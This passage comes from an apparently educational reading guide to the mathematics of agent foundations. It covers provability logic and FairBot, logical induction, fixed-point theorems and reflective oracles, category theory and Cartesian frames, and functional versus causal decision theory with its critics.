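*Provability logic*, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), is the logic of □ without the rest of arithmetic. Its formulas contain only □, letters that stand for sentences, and connectives such as "and" and "if … then". It keeps conditions 1 and 2 and adds Löb's theorem, □(□P → P) → □P, as an axiom. Condition 3 then follows. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the theorems of GL are exactly the general laws about □ that PA can prove. GL is also *decidable*, meaning a program can determine whether any formula is a theorem. No program can do this for PA, because such a program could also solve the halting problem.

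For programs like FairBot, the calculation is easy to do by hand. We number levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and count □P as true at a level if P is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so □P is always true there, even when P is a contradiction. Each level depends only on lower ones, so we can fill in a table of truth values one level at a time, starting from 0.

| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
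|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The program's actual behaviour is the one it settles on at high levels. PA can prove a fact about that behaviour if the fact holds at every level, and PA+1 can prove it if it holds from level 1 upward. FairBot defects against DefectBot only from level 1 upward, so PrudentBot needs PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects, because PA can't.

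Barasz and colleagues used a computer program to check their results in this way. Provability logic also lets them prove results about all programs of this type at once. For example, a program that considers only how its opponent treats it can't provably cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, so the program can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. This is why PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats DefectBot.

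Löb's theorem is enough to follow the argument about two FairBots or the Löbian obstacle, and neither requires provability logic. The "spurious proofs" that can mislead an agent reasoning about its own action also arise from Löb's theorem.

### Probabilities for unproved sentences

An agent like FairBot treats a sentence it hasn't proved yet just like a false one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) instead gives every sentence a probability and revises that probability as proofs come in.

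An ordinary Dutch book is too strict a test for unproved theorems, so Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bookmaker's computing power. Each day, a slow *deductive process* reveals more theorems. By day *n*, it might have revealed every theorem with a PA proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true. The bookmaker is a *trader*, a program that takes the prices so far and outputs what to buy and sell. Its running time on day *n* must be bounded by a polynomial in *n*.

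A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is compatible with the theorems revealed so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but can rise without limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 before then, and every share from then on earns a profit of 50 cents. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose PA proves "P or Q" but neither P nor Q. A trader who buys ten shares of P at 20 cents and ten of Q at 30 cents has spent $5. Once the deductive process outputs "P or Q", the shares are together worth at least $10. The trader profits without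 knowing which sentence is true, because the two prices add up to less than $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many guarantees from this one criterion. Most of the arguments show that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could repeatedly profit from the flaw. For example, each price converges to a limit, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limits obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences that PA refutes, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that PA can't decide.

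Other guarantees concern how the prices behave before any proof appears:

- Suppose a program can quickly write down a series of theorems, one a day. The price of each day's theorem on its own day tends to $1, however long its proof is. If a slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor learns to expect this of the *n*th output by day *n*, even if computing that output would take far longer.
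- If the digits of π look random to every efficient trader, the price of "the *n*th digit is 7" tends to 10 cents.
- Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 80 cents". A price below 80 cents makes it true, so traders want to buy, and a price of 80 cents or more makes it false, so they want to sell. The price tends to 80 cents as *n* grows.

The last of these works only because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would balance the market. With continuous orders, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a balancing price exists.

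Logical inductors also reach a kind of trust that proof can't provide. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the probability that an inductor assigns on day *n* to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as *n* grows. But its probability for "PA is consistent" stays below 1 even in the limit, because PA can't prove it. An inductor also trusts its own future beliefs. Roughly, its current probability for a sentence is at least 95%, conditional on its later probability for that sentence being above 95%. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because it doesn't require proof, but it isn't enough to justify building successors, since it covers only the inductor's own later beliefs and holds only in the long run.

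It is reasonable to want a reasoner to become certain, in the limit, of every true universal law as it sees more and more instances. No computable method can do this while also having consistent beliefs in the limit, so logical inductors don't do it.

### Why it is no practical algorithm

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* lists all the efficient traders, limits each one's losses, and combines them into a single trader in which later ones count for less. On day *n* it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true, so the total gain over all days is less than $1. The search is by brute force. If the combined trader deals in 50 sentences, the algorithm may have to check all of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible truth assignments for each set of prices it tries.

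A faster program would not solve the whole problem, because nobody can calculate how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose we could calculate, for any sentence and any price below $1, a day after which the sentence would stay above that price if it were a theorem. A sentence that isn't a theorem has a limiting price below $1, so its price would eventually be too low for a theorem on that day, and we would know that it had no proof. Since we could find a proof of any theorem by searching, we could then decide whether PA proves any given sentence, which is impossible.

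The criterion also guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Someone could replace the prices on any finite number of days with nonsense, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. A user cannot direct the algorithm to spend more computation on a question that matters for a decision.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction, an ideal that inspired practical methods of combining predictions. Some later work borrows from their algorithm. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), for example, trains language models using bettors with limited abilities, including an adversary that learns. This suggests the idea of a limited bookmaker may prove more useful than the original algorithm.

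### Which chapters to read, and what to leave out

Soares recommends the first 18 chapters of *Computability and Logic*, by George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey. A reader who wants only the results above can be more selective. Chapters 1–4 cover diagonalization and the halting problem. Chapters 9, 10 and 14 explain the sentences of first-order logic, their meanings and their proofs. Chapters 15–18 show how to encode proofs as numbers and prove Gödel's and Löb's theorems. Chapters 5–8, on equivalent definitions of computability, need only a quick look before chapter 16.

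Chapter 27 introduces provability logic. Soares suggests the first five chapters of Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* for those who want to work on programs like FairBot, and four more for enthusiasts. Barasz and colleagues take the theorems they need from a 43-page introduction by Per Lindström.

*Logical Induction* is over 120 pages long but uses little logic. Readers need to know how "and", "or" and "not" work, that Peano arithmetic can describe computations, and what polynomial time means. The proofs are harder because they use limits and inequalities, so a course in analysis is better preparation than a second course in logic. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the logical induction criterion and the existence theorem more briefly.

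None of these results uses forcing (the main technique for showing that set theory can't settle a question), large cardinals, or most of model theory, which studies the structures that satisfy a set of axioms. But some related work does need more than the chapters above:

- Research on the Löbian obstacle considers long sequences of theories, each of which adds the consistency of the one before. Recursive ordinals number the stages of such a sequence when it continues past all the finite ones. Soares suggests a paper by Torkel Franzén for this.
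- Haim Gaifman's work from 1964 assigns probabilities to the models of a theory. Garrabrant and colleagues use it to show that their limiting prices form a probability measure, so it draws on measure theory as well as logic.
- Marcus Hutter and colleagues assign probabilities to sentences on the assumption of unlimited computing power, including devices that solve the halting problem and still harder ones. Their readers need to know how logicians rank uncomputable problems by difficulty.
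- *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) studies the limits of computable inductive logics. Its sources include Solomon Feferman's 1960 work on how theories represent their own axioms, and a version of Gödel's second theorem for theories whose axioms a program may be unable to list.

Model theory is the subject whose importance newcomers are most likely to overestimate. Soares originally recommended the first two chapters of Chang and Keisler's advanced model theory textbook to people who wanted to study self-modifying agents. He later recommended Herbert Enderton's introduction to logic instead.

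## Why are fixed-point theorems recommended, and when does category theory help?

The self-referring sentences behind Gödel's and Löb's theorems, the balanced prices of a logical inductor and the solution to the Bellman equation are all fixed points. Fixed points often come up when agents reason about themselves or each other, because the agents need predictions that stay true after everyone has reacted to them.

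Matching Pennies is a simple example. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each can work out what the other will do. If the first were going to play heads, the second would play tails, so the first would switch to tails. Likewise, a prediction that the first will play tails leads the first to play heads. The function from predictions of the first player's choice to the actual choice swaps heads and tails, so it has no fixed point, and no definite prediction can be right. But if a prediction can be a probability, swapping turns a probability *p* of heads into 1 − *p*, so 1/2 is a fixed point.

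Garrabrant's advice to learn all the fixed-point theorems comes with *Fixed Points*, a 2018 sequence with about thirty exercises in three sets:

- The topological set starts with a path whose corners are blue or green, with a different colour at each end. The student shows that an odd number of edges join different colours, and works up from there to the theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani.
- The diagonal set goes from Cantor's theorem to a program that prints its own text, then to Gödel's second theorem, Löb's theorem and Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth.
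- The iterative set covers functions that reach a fixed point by repetition. One exercise is to prove that gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, converges quickly on a smooth bowl-shaped function.

Garrabrant says the exercises have no direct connection to AI safety and need little more than a first course in each subject. *Fixed Point Discussion* illustrates the theorems' range by matching one result to each of five branches of pure mathematics: Lawvere's theorem to algebra, Banach's to analysis, Brouwer's to topology, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to logic, and Sperner's lemma to combinatorics.

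### Contraction: finding the answer by repetition

A function is a *contraction* if there is a number *q* below 1 such that any two points at distance *d* end up at most *qd* apart. By Banach's theorem, a contraction of a complete space (one with no missing limits) has exactly one fixed point, and applying the function repeatedly leads to it from any starting point.

To see why, suppose the first application moves a point by a distance *d*. The second moves it by at most *qd*, the third by at most *q*²*d*, and so on. These steps add up to at most *d*/(1 − *q*), so the point approaches a limit, which the function leaves unchanged. There can't be two fixed points, because the function would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are.

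The Bellman equation gives the value V(s) of each state in a Markov decision process. If a reward one step later is worth only γ times as much, the equation is

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

V appears on both sides, so the solution is a fixed point of the function that takes a guess at V and returns the right-hand side. Suppose two guesses differ by at most *d* in every state. Their averages over the next state also differ by at most *d*, and multiplying by γ reduces this bound to γ*d*. Choosing the best action can't raise the bound, so the function is a contraction with *q* = γ.

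For example, suppose an agent can wait, which earns 1 and leaves it where it is, or cash in, which earns 5 and ends the process. Let γ be 0.9, and start by guessing that the agent's position is worth 0. Cashing in is then worth 5 and waiting is worth 1, so the next guess is 5. With that guess, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so waiting is now better and the next guess is 5.5. The next two guesses are 5.95 and 6.355, and the guesses keep rising towards 10, which is the fixed point because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

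With a discount of 0.9, each step multiplies the largest error by at most 0.9. Since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01, 44 steps reduce the error at least a hundredfold. With a discount of 0.99, guaranteeing the same reduction takes 459 steps. With no discount, waiting adds 1 to the guess at every step, so the guesses never converge.

A function can bring every pair of points closer together and still have no fixed point. On the numbers from 1 upward, *x* + 1/*x* is an example, with no fixed point because 1/*x* is never zero. For this function, no single *q* below 1 bounds the ratio of the new distance to the old one for all pairs.

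### Continuity: knowing that an answer exists

Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous function from a non-empty, compact, convex set to itself has a fixed point. In finitely many dimensions, "compact" means closed and bounded. The function only needs to be continuous, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the fixed point.

A continuous function *f* from the interval [0, 1] to itself must have a fixed point. Its values lie between 0 and 1, so *f*(*x*) − *x* is at least 0 at *x* = 0 and at most 0 at *x* = 1. This difference varies continuously, so it must equal 0 somewhere, and *f*(*x*) = *x* there. The endpoints matter because the function *x*/2 has no fixed point among the numbers strictly between 0 and 1.

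For a triangle, the exercises use Sperner's lemma, the two-dimensional version of the coloured path. We divide the triangle into many small ones and colour each corner according to the rough direction in which the function moves it. The lemma guarantees a small triangle with all three colours, so the function moves its corners in three different directions. As we make the divisions finer, some of these triangles close in on a point that the function does not move.

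Game theorists use these theorems to show that games have equilibria. A *mixed strategy* gives each action a probability. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better on average by changing only their own strategy, so each strategy is a best response to the others. *Nash equilibrium and Sperner's lemma* (Feige, 2024) describes such an equilibrium as a fixed point of the game.

Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly to best responses because they can jump. In Matching Pennies, the first player's best response is tails if the second plays heads less than half the time, and heads if the second plays heads more than half the time. At exactly half, every mixture is equally good. Kakutani's theorem covers this case by letting the function return a set of points. If each set is non-empty and convex, and the function's graph is closed, then some point belongs to the set the function returns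 for it. Any mixture of best responses is also a best response, so the sets are convex, and the other conditions hold too. Every finite game therefore has a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the only one is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2.

Many games have several equilibria. Drivers who want to keep to the same side of the road can all keep left or all keep right, and Kakutani's theorem gives no reason to prefer either. There may not even be a stable way to choose. If a function shifts every point between 0 and 1 slightly to the left, stopping at 0, its only fixed point is 0, however small the shift. If it shifts them to the right instead, stopping at 1, its only fixed point is 1. An agent that acts on the fixed point could therefore change its behaviour completely after a tiny change in the problem. A commenter on *Fixed Point Discussion* also points out that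 some computable continuous functions from a square to itself have no computable fixed point.

### Predicting an equally powerful agent

Two programs playing Matching Pennies can't predict each other by simulation, because neither would finish. Giving them a device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs doesn't help, since each opponent is now a program with such a device. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that use it.

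Someone asks the oracle whether a program M returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

The random answers prevent paradoxes. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always return 1, so that answer would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and either answer is acceptable.

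The oracle has to be consistent for every program at once. Fallenstein and colleagues treat all its answer probabilities and the programs' output probabilities as one point in an infinite-dimensional space. They map each point to the set of points that correctly respond to it, then apply an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. Brouwer's theorem would not be enough, because there is a range of correct responses when the true probability is exactly *p*.

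An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. Suppose action 0 pays $20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 pays $15, with a utility of 0.75. The probability is 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0. The same method works if the payoffs depend on other agents that use the oracle, since the program can include them like any other part of the world.

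Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium, some oracle leads them to play it. So in a game with several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one they play. This supports Kosoy's objection to a shared oracle, because reflective oracles make mutual prediction consistent but don't explain how independent agents would arrive at the same fixed point.

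Researchers have since returned to the grain of truth problem, the search for a class of strategies that contains its own learners. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, report that the 2016 solution by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein did not fully solve the original problem, which is about Bayesian players in a repeated game. Their new class contains every computable strategy and an optimal strategy for every reasonable prior over the class. They prove that Bayesian players who use it in a known repeated game come close to playing a Nash equilibrium. The strategies are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce better and better approximations to them but can't determine how good the current one is.

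*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, each agent's hypotheses describe a whole universe that includes the agent. The paper proves that idealised agents of this kind can predict one another consistently.

### Diagonalization, and what a category is

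F. William Lawvere's 1969 paper *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* gives a single theorem that covers the diagonal arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski. The version for sets uses a table whose rows and columns are both labelled by the members of a set A and whose entries come from a set B. Each row defines a function from A to B, which sends each column's label to the entry in that column. The theorem states that if every function from A to B appears as a row, then every function from B to itself has a fixed point.

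The proof applies *g* to each entry on the diagonal. This gives a function h(x) = g(E(x, x)) from A to B, which must be one of the rows, say row *a*. The entry in row *a*, column *a* is E(a, a), but by the definition of *h* it is also g(E(a, a)). So *g* sends E(a, a) to itself.

Cantor's theorem, that every set has more subsets than members, follows from Lawvere's theorem by contradiction. Suppose each member of a set A could be matched with a subset of A so that every subset appeared. In a table with a row and a column for each member of A, let the entry in row *a* and column *x* be 1 if *x* belongs to the subset matched with *a*, and 0 otherwise. Every function from A to {0, 1} describes a subset, so every such function would be a row. By Lawvere's theorem, every function from {0, 1} to itself would then have a fixed point, but the function that swaps 0 and 1 has none. A small example shows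 where the missing subset comes from.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Diagonal, swapped | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row differs from row 1 in column 1, from row 2 in column 2 and from row 3 in column 3, so it can't be any of them.

For ordinary sets, Lawvere's theorem can only prove impossibility results. Higuchi (2025) notes in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that a complete table exists only if B has exactly one member, since any larger set has a function with no fixed point. But the diagonal lemma and self-printing programs do produce fixed points, because their tables need to list only the functions that a formula or program can express.

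Category theory gives a general way to restrict the functions. A *category* consists of objects and *morphisms*, which are arrows from one object to another. We can follow one morphism with another to get a third, it doesn't matter how we group a longer chain, and every object has an identity morphism that changes nothing. For example, one category has topological spaces, such as the circle, as its objects and continuous functions as its morphisms. Turning the circle by 90 degrees is a morphism from the circle to itself, but cutting it open isn't, because the cut is not continuous. In this category, Lawvere's table only needs to list the continuous functions.

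One of Garrabrant's exercises is to show that no space X has points that continuously list every continuous function from X to the circle, because a rotation of the circle can leave no point fixed. This argument doesn't rule out such a space for the interval from 0 to 1, since every continuous function from the interval to itself has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Garrabrant therefore asked whether one exists. If the points of X are agents and the numbers in the interval are probabilities of cooperating, X would contain an agent for every continuous way of responding to other agents. *Fixed Points* includes a proposal to use reflective oracles as a solution.

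A *functor* maps one category to another, sending objects to objects and morphisms to morphisms while preserving identities and composition. For example, one functor sends each set to the set of its subsets. It turns squaring, a function on numbers, into a function on sets of numbers that sends {−1, 1, 2} to {1, 4}.

### A test case: Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, use these ideas to describe agents without fixing a boundary between agent and environment in advance. A *Cartesian frame* has a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a table showing the world that results from each pair of options. In an example from Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella and the environment decides the weather.

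| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |

An agent can *ensure* a fact if some row contains only worlds where it is true, and *prevent* it if some row contains only worlds where it is false. An agent that can do both *controls* the fact. This agent controls whether it carries an umbrella, but not whether it rains. If we add a column for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born, the agent controls nothing, because every row now includes the world where the meteor strikes.

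An agent can *observe* whether it is raining if, for any two of its options, it has a third that matches the first in rain and the second in sun. The agent in the table can't observe this, because it has no row for "umbrella only if it rains". An agent that looks out of the window first has this row and another for "umbrella only if it is sunny", so it can.

No agent can observe a fact it controls, as long as the environment has at least one option. If this agent could observe whether it carries an umbrella, it would need an option to carry one exactly when it isn't carrying one. This is a diagonal argument, like the one about the program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer.

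Morphisms let us compare agents. A morphism from one frame to another consists of two functions. The function *g* sends each of the first agent's options to one of the second's, while *h* sends each of the second environment's options back to one of the first's. They must satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every option *a* of the first agent and *f* of the second environment, where · and ⋆ look up the resulting world in the first and second tables. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes this as telling the second agent how to "strategy-steal" from the first. The agent without a window has a morphism to the agent with one, which leaves each option and type of weather unchanged. There is no morphism back. The worlds record the weather, so *h* must send rain to rain and sun to sun, but then "umbrella only if it rains" has no matching row in the smaller table.

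Garrabrant and colleagues also use frames to describe subagents, such as a sales department within a company. A person who has made a commitment can be a subagent of the person they were before, because the commitment removes some options.

A functor lets us describe the same situation in less detail. Suppose we care only about whether the agent stays dry. Carrying an umbrella then gives "dry, dry", and going without gives "wet, dry". The two extra rows for the agent with a window become copies of these, so the two agents are the same once we delete duplicates. Because the change of description is a functor, any morphism between detailed frames is still a morphism between the simpler ones.

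Frames assume that the agent can choose freely, so they don't solve the puzzle of what it would mean for the program that always returns Two to choose otherwise.

### Which work needs category theory?

Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes Saunders Mac Lane's *Categories for the Working Mathematician* and singles out the chapters on basic definitions, limits, adjoints and monads. Garrabrant's reason for learning category theory is that explaining something in terms of its parts requires looking at it on several levels at once. The functor in the umbrella example is one way to do this.

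Wentworth's *Study Guide* warns students about subjects that "advertise extreme generality, but are rarely useful in practice", and says much high-level mathematics is like this, without naming category theory. A reader who wanted category theory added to the guide called it extremely useful for modelling but gave no example.

The umbrella example gives some support to Wentworth's warning. We can check that a morphism is still a morphism under the simpler description by replacing the worlds on both sides of its equation with "wet" or "dry", without knowing what a functor is. The general theory saves more work for someone who has to combine many frames and track how the operations interact.

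Reflective oracles, the recent work on the grain of truth problem and the infra-Bayesian results above do not need category theory. Readers can also understand diagonal arguments without it. In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, Yanofsky restates Lawvere's theorem using only sets and functions, but he concedes that this might be a mistake, since only category theory gives the exact general statement.

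Most newcomers can wait to learn category theory. Even *Cartesian Frames* works mostly with tables and leaves the categorical details to an appendix. The full theory of Cartesian frames does need category theory, because its rules for combining and dividing agents come from Chu spaces, which mathematicians mostly study as categories. General versions of Lawvere's theorem also need it, such as the one in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010), on paradoxes about two people's beliefs about each other. Someone who wants to read further about Cartesian frames can start with Mac Lane's first chapter, on categories, functors and natural transformations, and look up later material as needed.

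## Which parts of decision theory and game theory matter?

AIXI and the agents that consult a reflective oracle choose the action with the highest expected utility. Decision theorists study why an agent should choose this way and how it can work out the expected utility of an action it may never take. Game theory deals with several agents whose choices affect one another.

### Where utility functions come from

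A *lottery* gives each of several outcomes a probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that compares lotteries, and set out conditions on its preferences. In their modern form, there are four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
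- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does.

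Suppose someone likes concerts best, then the cinema, then staying at home. We can give the concert a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. By completeness and continuity, some chance of the concert, with home as the alternative, is exactly as good as the cinema. If that chance is 70%, the cinema has a utility of 0.7. Independence lets us swap the cinema for this lottery wherever it appears, so an even chance of cinema or home is as good as a 35% chance of the concert. Every lottery reduces to a chance of the concert in this way. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so we can't use the numbers to compare how much two people want something.

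Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent is given the probabilities, whereas Savage derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences. In his framework, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If an agent would rather bet on rain than make the same bet on a fair coin, it considers rain more than 50% likely. The states must not depend on the act. Otherwise a student could argue that they shouldn't study, because they will either pass or fail and in both cases would rather not have studied.

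Richard Jeffrey dropped this restriction. In his framework the agent gives probabilities to everything, including its own acts, and the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) V(A and S)

where the sum covers the possible states S. Studying can now win, because passing is more likely given that the student studies. One cost is that an agent's preferences usually no longer determine a single probability function.

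### Newcomb's problem

Jeffrey's formula treats an act as evidence about the state of the world, which is controversial when the act has no effect on that state. Robert Nozick published the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise.

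*Evidential decision theory* applies Jeffrey's formula:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

It would still favour one box if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act only by what it causes. The opaque box is already full or empty when the agent chooses. If it is full with probability *p*, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Causal agents therefore take both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this, so causal agents usually leave with $1,000.

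Judea Pearl's causal models make the difference exact. A causal model is a Bayesian network whose arrows run from causes to effects. Here the agent's disposition influences both its act and the prediction, and the act and the prediction together determine the payoff. *Conditioning* on an act changes the probabilities of its causes as well as its effects, so taking one box is evidence of a full box. *Intervening* on an act, written do(act), deletes the arrows into it, sets its value and recalculates only what lies downstream. The joint probability loses its factor for the act and keeps the others:

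P(disposition, prediction, payoff | do(act)) = P(disposition) × P(prediction | disposition) × P(payoff | act, prediction)

Suppose half of all agents are disposed to take one box. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 given that the agent takes one box, but with probability 0.5 if we intervene to make the agent take one box. Under intervention, the expected value of taking one box is $500,000, and that of taking both is $501,000.

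Causal theory looks better in the smoking lesion problem, which imagines that smoking is harmless but that a lesion makes people love smoking and also usually gives them cancer. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though refusing doesn't reduce its risk of cancer. Some defenders of evidential theory reply that an agent who notices its own craving already has this evidence, so smoking tells it nothing more. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same defence leads the agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

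### Functional and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory under which the agent takes one box and also smokes. In *functional decision theory*, the agent intervenes on the output of the mathematical function that its reasoning computes, instead of on its physical act. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which don't affect each other but show the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent computes the same function as the agent, so her prediction varies with the function's output, and the values are again $990,000 and $11,000. The lesion doesn't compute this function, so it stays fixed and the agent smokes.

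In *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev helped develop, an agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives an act for every possible observation. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, and follows that policy whatever it observes.

This matters if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if she predicts that an agent who sees it full will leave the $1,000. Causal and evidential agents both take the extra $1,000 when they see the second box full. The table shows how the policies compare in advance, assuming the agent takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty.

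| Policy on seeing a full box | Chance that the box is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take both | 0.01 | $11,000 |

Functional decision theory also leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is no stranger than paying the driver in a problem of Derek Parfit's. In this problem, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will rescue them only if she believes they will pay her $1,000 once safe. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy, so she probably won't rescue someone who would see no point in paying afterward.

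In functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has the right graph, and they say that finding it is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for arrows that run from mathematical facts.

### What academic philosophers object to

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines an agent that must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, while Right is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have put no bomb there. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends Left because, if the agent's function returned Left, there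 would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks no acceptable theory can tell an agent to burn when it can see the bomb and knows what each choice will lead to.

Demski replied that taking Left is best according to the probabilities that define the problem. A policy of taking Left leads to death once in 10²⁴ cases, while always taking Right costs $100 every time. Left is therefore better in advance unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill objected that judging choices by the prior would make someone order avocado after discovering that they prefer hummus. Demski answered that the best policy in advance is to order whichever one turns out to taste better. This answer is correct, but it doesn't settle the bomb case, where the best policy and the best act differ.

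Someone who designs an agent before it meets any predictor has a good reason to compare policies, but it doesn't follow that taking Left is rational once the agent sees the bomb. MacAskill would judge the policy and the act separately, so that an act can be wrong even though it comes from the best disposition. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a related point about the claim that functional agents get more utility. An agent that never pays blackmailers will face less blackmail, but among agents already facing it, those who pay a $1 demand do better than those who refuse and are ruined. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, would rather build a causal agent that cares about other people and has some pride.

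Other objections don't depend on intuitions about strange cases. MacAskill points out that a predictor may not model the agent's reasoning at all. If Scots tend to take one box and the English two, the predictor need only know where the agent comes from, and functional decision theory then seems to recommend taking both boxes. It may also be unclear whether two machines compute the same function. If one calculator shows a minus sign wherever another shows none, whether they compute the same function depends on what the sign means to their users. Demski accepts that these problems are real, but thinks they also affect the older theories when the agent is a program that can reason about its own code.

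Schwarz's most serious objection is to the theory's use of impossible suppositions. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a contradiction. If the function returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "two boxes" implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about both an unproved claim and its negation, though one of them must be false. This shows that people have workable habits for such cases, but it doesn't provide the rule the theory needs.

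The argument continued in 2026. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) repeats the charge that the theory is too vague to recommend anything. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) calls the debate an impasse and suggests that the two sides are trying to do different things.

### The five-and-ten problem

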